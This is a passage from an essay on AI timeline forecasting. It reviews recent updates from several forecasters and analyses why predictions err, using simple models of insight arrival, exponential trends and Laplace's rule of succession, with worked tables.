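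They had made their previous forecasts less than three months before. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have only AI doing its research than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All of them now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

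| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, limited to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent gains in research judgement continue at the same rate | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation figures keep rising as they have | Late 2027 |
| Anthropic staff's estimates of their own speed-up keep rising | Mid-2028 |

These four results all rely on a short run of data, largely from one company, so they are not independent confirmations. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November, and Lifland and colleagues have not settled on an explanation for the error. They also found that the model gives later dates if it has to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

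An AI that could do all white-collar work would pass Patel's video-editor test. The update therefore implies at least a 35% to 65% chance of strong continual learning by the end of 2027, about a year earlier than Kokotajlo's forecast in 2025. He explained the link in a discussion with Ege Erdil, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He expects weaknesses such as needing too much data to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has automated AI research.

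### Patel's reversal

In December 2025 Patel had called this route to continual learning "super implausible". He did not see how an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities could solve a problem that people had been working on for most of a century.

On 13 November 2026 Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was probably most of a decade away.

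Patel's evidence included METR's report and figures from OpenAI, whose heaviest internal users of AI went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day to over $7,000 during the summer. He gave particular weight to mathematics, where AI had solved major problems by persistently combining known ideas. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, had objected that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. He thinks they matter even less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a new training method works and does not need a theory of why.

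Patel still says that current models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive, but he no longer thinks an AI needs those abilities to invent a system that has them. His new date of 2030 for expert-level AI in every field implies that his video editor will arrive at least two years earlier than he forecast in 2025.

The AI researcher Cindy Wu objected that someone has to define a measure of progress before AI can improve it, and that finding one a system cannot game is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. The video game test is a reasonable quick test of learning, but nobody knows how well it predicts six months of learning on the job, and measuring that learning directly takes six months per attempt. METR's estimate is fairly good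 evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that faster research will soon produce a model that learns like an employee.

### Erdil's and Lambert's slower forecasts

Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI will rapidly surpass every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about how long AI could keep improving itself without more computing power or new data from the world. Kokotajlo thinks better AI finds better methods, which produce better AI, and that this could achieve years of progress in months. Erdil accepts that such a loop might happen but does not think there is enough evidence to expect it.

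His median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation would include jobs that people can learn only by doing them, so his median for strong continual learning should be no later than 2040 and could be much earlier. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Beating the games would be evidence about the AI's ability to learn only if it had not trained on them.

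In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years models will be better than any human engineer at making large numbers of chips work together. He also thinks AI could automate research on initial training, at least the choice of architecture and data for the current class of models, in two to three years. Much of this work has measures that an agent can improve, such as training speed or cost per answer. But he does not expect the resulting models to be "dramatically different in nature".

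That is compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, because research can go much faster and still mostly make the same kind of model cheaper and better at tasks with clear answers. Faster research of this kind would also improve learning on the job if Lambert is right that context and computing power are enough. But if Patel is right that models need a new way to learn, it would help only if the automated researchers could find one.

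### Intrinsic drive and architectural growth

None of the forecasts in the table gives a date for intrinsic drive or architectural growth. Forecasts of human-level AI imply a date for continual learning but not for these two, because an AI could do every white-collar job with a network of fixed size and without choosing its own projects.

The closest thing to a forecast of intrinsic drive is a forecast of research taste, which includes skill at deciding what to study next. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company's model has better taste than a quarter of its scientists by January 2027. The AI Futures Project's revised forecasting model puts real systems further ahead. When Lifland and colleagues limited it to runs that matched METR's estimate, AI in the typical run already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. But a system could be good at choosing experiments for an employer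 and still have no motive to explore when nobody has given it a goal.

The forecasts closest to architectural growth are Lambert's estimate of two to three years for automating architecture design, which means 2028 or 2029, and the new memory described in *AI 2027*. Sundar Pichai expressed a similar hope for automated network design in 2017. All of these concern better designs for developers to train. None gives a date for a network that can build the parts it lacks when it encounters unfamiliar tasks after release.

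## Why the estimates go wrong

A good explanation of why AI forecasts go wrong has to account for errors in both directions. Simon and Newell's date for a computer chess champion was 30 years too early, and the 2024 survey's date for solving a problem of Millennium standing was 28 years too late. Readers therefore can't correct the forecasts just by adding a few years.

### Vague targets and wrong prerequisites

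Vagueness is the easiest fault to find. Simon and Newell did not say what made a theorem important, so their forecast could be off by 9, 29 or 59 years, depending on the definition. A vague target can also become harder to use as it gets closer. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord compares human-level AI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can plan for it from the valley, but once inside, they may disagree about when they entered it. He mentions a February 2026 *Nature* article arguing that existing AI already counted as AGI.

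Vague wording explains many arguments about who was right, but forecasters have also made large errors about precise targets. Everyone knew what it meant to beat a Go champion or score 50% on the MATH benchmark, and the forecasts for both were years too late. A shared definition does not produce agreement either. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, that people with similar training who work in the same organization with the same data often reach very different conclusions.

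Mistaken beliefs about what an ability requires explain more of the errors. Dreyfus thought that good chess required fringe consciousness, but Deep Blue won without it. Patel recalls asking Dario Amodei why language models that knew so much could not connect ideas from different fields to make discoveries. Two years later, AI began doing this in mathematics, and it has now done so hundreds of times without first learning to ask deep questions of its own. Forecasters who assume that a machine must work the way a person does tend to predict dates that are too late.

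Leaving out a requirement has the opposite effect. Hinton's date was too early because he treated reading images as nearly all of a radiologist's job. Ord gives a longer history of this mistake in Robert Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Mathematicians once spent about half their time on numerical calculations, until calculators took these over. From about 1980, software took over most of their algebra as well. Neither change made mathematicians unnecessary, because they still had to prove theorems, choose questions and invent theories. Ord argues that benchmarks have the same problem, because an AI that masters one may still lack anywhere from one to ten further layers of ability.

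### Waiting for insights

A simple model shows how much these mistakes matter. Suppose an ability requires *k* separate insights, which arrive at random at an average rate of *r* a year. The chance that all of them have arrived within *t* years is

*P* = 1 − *e*^(−*rt*) × (1 + *rt* + (*rt*)²/2! + … + (*rt*)^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!)

If the ability requires three insights and one arrives every two years on average, *r* is 0.5. After four years *rt* is 2, so the chance is 1 − 0.135 × (1 + 2 + 2), or 32%.

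| Insights required | Median wait | 80% range | Median wait at twice the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 years | 0.2 to 4.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 3 | 5.3 years | 2.2 to 10.6 years | 2.7 years |
| 5 | 9.3 years | 4.9 to 16.0 years | 4.7 years |

A forecaster's median will be about four years too late if they count three insights when a different method needs only one, and about four years too early if they overlook two further requirements. Even a forecaster who knows that three insights are needed, and knows the exact rate, has an 80% range more than eight years wide.

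The model also shows why the predicted wait in a reasonable forecast can stay the same for years and then drop suddenly. If two years pass without an insight, the median wait is still 5.3 years, so the predicted date moves two years later. When the first of the three insights arrives, the median wait falls to 3.4 years.

Nobody knows the right numbers for continual learning, and people usually recognize an insight only afterwards. The model also treats insights as independent, although one may make the next easier to find, and it leaves out the time needed to turn the last insight into a working product. Insights have not arrived at a single rate either. Attention, residual connections and layer normalization, three of the transformer's main parts, appeared within two years of one another, while remedies for forgetting have accumulated since 1990 without solving the problem.

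An error in an estimated rate can distort a forecast as much as an error in a count. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built a detailed forecast of transformative AI from estimates of the computation it would require. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, nearly all her inputs were about right, but she misjudged the speed of algorithmic progress, on which there was only one study at the time.

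The model probably suits some periods better than others. In *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, calls 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expects an age of research from 2026. If he is right, dates will depend more on when people or AI systems find new ideas and less on how quickly companies can buy chips.

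### Exponential growth

Many measures of AI grow by doubling, and people who expect them to rise by a fixed amount each year underestimate their growth. Suppose the longest task an AI can complete has risen from half an hour to one hour in six months. If it keeps doubling at that pace, it will reach 16 hours in two years and a working month, about 167 hours, in less than four. Someone who expects it to rise by half an hour every six months will predict three hours after two years and a working month after 166 years.

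Todd says his FrontierMath forecast was too low partly because he was thinking in percentage points. That mistake does not explain why the LEAP experts' forecast for METR's time horizon soon looked too low. They expected it to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of 2026, doubling about every 216 days. This is very close to the long-run average of 210 days that Ryan Greenblatt gave in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025). In 2025 the doubling time had been about 135 days, and at that pace the time horizon would have reached 5.6 hours by the end of 2026. The comparison is rough because Greenblatt's figures are for a 50% success rate and LEAP's are for 80%. Still, the experts seem to have known that the growth was exponential but chosen too slow a rate.

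Choosing the faster recent rate is not always safer. Greenblatt thought it plausible that AI would succeed at eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025. When it did not, he lowered his chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. The next year he made the opposite mistake, expecting much less acceleration than METR then estimated at Anthropic.

### Incentives and expertise

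AI companies have a reason to give early dates, because they raise money and recruit staff partly on expectations. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research was sceptical of this forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, and knew of no other AI company with an official date. Selection can also skew estimates early without anyone exaggerating, because people who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to work on it, talk about it in public and answer surveys about it.

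But a forecaster with a motive may still be right. The head of Google DeepMind had a strong incentive to promote his company's work, and he was nearly right about when AI would solve a Millennium problem. Anthropic's date has not yet passed, and AI has already solved a Millennium problem in mathematics, a field Anthropic named. Incentives to sound optimistic also cannot explain why survey respondents gave a median date of 2054 for such a solution.

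A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore as saying that his law about the growth of computer chips became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because every company feared falling behind it. A forecast that AI will arrive soon may likewise attract money and researchers, and so become more accurate.

Knowing how to build AI is also different from knowing how to forecast it. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how to weight AI researchers' forecasts against those of superforecasters. They also repeat Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts. In the Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters were further off than the experts on all four AI results, so poor forecasting technique was probably not the main problem.

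### Faster research and long failures

AI speeding up AI research cannot explain the errors about chess, Go or Atari, because people did nearly all the research at the time. It could cause much larger errors from now on. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled. If insights also came twice as fast, every waiting time in the model would halve.

The acceleration may not happen. Ord points out that AI research involves choosing experiments and inventing new designs as well as writing code. In 张's account of Patel's September discussion, Charlie O'Neill worried that further progress might require a new basic method that current AI could not invent. Forecasts may therefore be years too late if they ignore the acceleration, or years too early if they rely on it.

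Changes in the pace of research also affect how much a long failure means. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for 37 years, since 1989, and still have no general solution. One way to turn this into a forecast is the rule of succession, devised by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for cases where the only evidence is a record of successes and failures. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial also fails is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Multiplying these chances together for the next *m* trials gives

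chance of success = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

With 37 failures and five more years, this is 5/43, or about 12%.

But a year of research in 1992 involved far fewer people and computers than one in 2026. A trial could instead be a fixed amount of research effort. If as much effort goes into the next five years as went into all the past years combined, those five years count as another 37 trials, and the chance of success is 37/75, or about 49%.

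Steady growth can produce that much effort. If effort has always grown by 15% a year, the total doubles every five years. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* used a growth rate of 11% for the number of AI researchers. At that rate, the next five years would include 69% as much effort as all previous years combined, and the chance would be 40%.

Both readings inherit a flaw in Laplace's rule, which gives a new problem a 50% chance of being solved in the first trial. The chance of success within the first year is therefore 50% if each trial is a year, but 92% if each trial is a month. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction for this dependence on the unit of time. After 37 years the unit hardly matters, but the optimistic starting point still does. Davidson chooses a more realistic chance for the first trial, 1/*X*, which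 changes the formula to *m* / (*n* + *m* + *X* − 1).

| Chance in the first trial | Next five years count as 5 trials | Next five years count as 37 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 49% |
| 1/10 | 10% | 45% |
| 1/100 | 4% | 21% |
| 1/300 | 1% | 10% |

Davidson's central value for AGI was 1/300 for the first year. Forgetting is a narrower problem, so a higher value seems reasonable, but the record doesn't establish what it should be. In every row, counting effort makes the estimate several times higher. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 also rose, from 4% counting calendar years to 8% counting researchers' work and 15% counting computation.

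The rule also does not count partial progress, such as the methods that reduced forgetting in 2025 and 2026. It assumes that each unit of effort is equally useful, but much of the new effort may go into tasks that are easier to measure. Even if forgetting were solved, a model could not learn a job unless it could work out what was worth learning.

A test of the calendar version is under way. Sempere (2023), in *Measure is unceasing*, applied Laplace's rule to 206 unsolved mathematical conjectures, using only the age of each. The rule gave a 90% chance that 6 to 16 would be solved within three years, and 11 to 24 within five. The three-year period ended before most of AI's mathematical results of 2026, but the five-year period runs until around the end of 2027. If far more than 24 have been solved by then, counting years will have failed because the effort per year changed.

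### When trends work

Simple extrapolation has often worked, even though forecasts have been unreliable. AI Digest's volunteers came close on several benchmarks a year ahead, and individual forecasters in the Persuasion Tournament did not beat a rule that continued the current trend. The volunteers' largest underestimate on a benchmark was for Cybench, the set of cybersecurity contests. Based on the reasons they gave, Epoch AI suspects this was partly because some of them had not extrapolated the existing trend.

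The model of insights can explain these successes too. If a score rises through about 100 small improvements a year, the number will usually fall between 90 and 110, so next year will look much like this one. If an ability depends on insights that arrive on average once every two years, there is a 61% chance of none in a given year, a 30% chance of one and a 9% chance of more. O'Neill described a similar effect in training, where a model's success rate on a single task can leap from 0.5% to 90% while the average over dozens of tasks rises smoothly.

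A smooth trend can change speed. Many of the volunteers who forecast AI companies' revenue assumed it would double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. Ord expects computing power to grow more slowly, because part of its past growth came from companies spending more and diverting existing chip production to AI, which cannot continue indefinitely. The measure used to track a trend may also become less trustworthy. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score.

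Forecasters have no trend to extrapolate for strong continual learning, because nobody has repeatedly measured how well AI systems learn a job over six months. Intrinsic drive and architectural growth don't even have an agreed test. Forecasters have to use another measure, such as METR's time horizon, and guess what level of it corresponds to the missing ability. Ord notes that nobody knows which time horizon would amount to AGI, even if the trend continues perfectly. Redwood Research's post adds that time horizons will probably stop meaning much once AI can reliably complete month-long tasks.

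Forecasts that use a measured ability to predict an unmeasured one are probably too early, because being able to measure an ability also speeds up progress on it, as it did for reasoning models. Ord says that an AI learning to run a profitable café by the kind of trial and error used to train reasoning models would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Kokotajlo expects a system that masters the measured tasks to find a way to learn the others, which could remove this bias.

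Sarma and colleagues rank the evidence in much the same order. They consider trends in computing power and investment highly robust, the continuation of scaling laws moderately robust, and predictions of specific dates least robust.

### Which way uncertainty moves a forecast

So many mistakes are a reason to be less sure of any date for AI, and so to give more probability to earlier dates as well as later ones. They don't show that AI must be further away than forecasters say. Suppose a forecaster who was certain that continual learning needed three insights now thinks that one, three and five are equally likely. With one insight every two years, her forecast changes from six years to an equal chance of two, six or ten years.

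| | Certain of three | One, three or five |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 5.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 80% range | 2.2 to 10.6 years | 0.7 to 12.6 years |
| Chance within one year | 1% | 14% |
| Chance of more than 12 years | 6% | 12% |

Her median hardly moves, but both extremes become more likely. Uncertainty about the rate can raise the average wait, since a wait can be very long but cannot be less than zero. Suppose the ability needs three insights. If they come every two years on average, the average wait is six years. If they are equally likely to come every one, two or four years on average, the average wait rises to seven years, while the median falls slightly to 5.1 years.

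Ord calls forecasts that take this uncertainty seriously "broad timelines". In March 2026, his median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from three to 100 years away. Kokotajlo's median at the time for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050. Their medians were eight years apart, yet each gave substantial probability to the other's date. Forethought also published Ord's warning to politicians against taking "nobody knows" as permission to assume whichever date suits them. He compares politicians who do this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't.

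Moving the whole forecast later requires separate evidence that its source tends to give dates that are too early. Some evidence of this exists for public statements, which have given dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. In mathematics and on most AI benchmarks since 2021, events have usually come sooner than the median forecaster expected, so the same reasoning would move those forecasts earlier.
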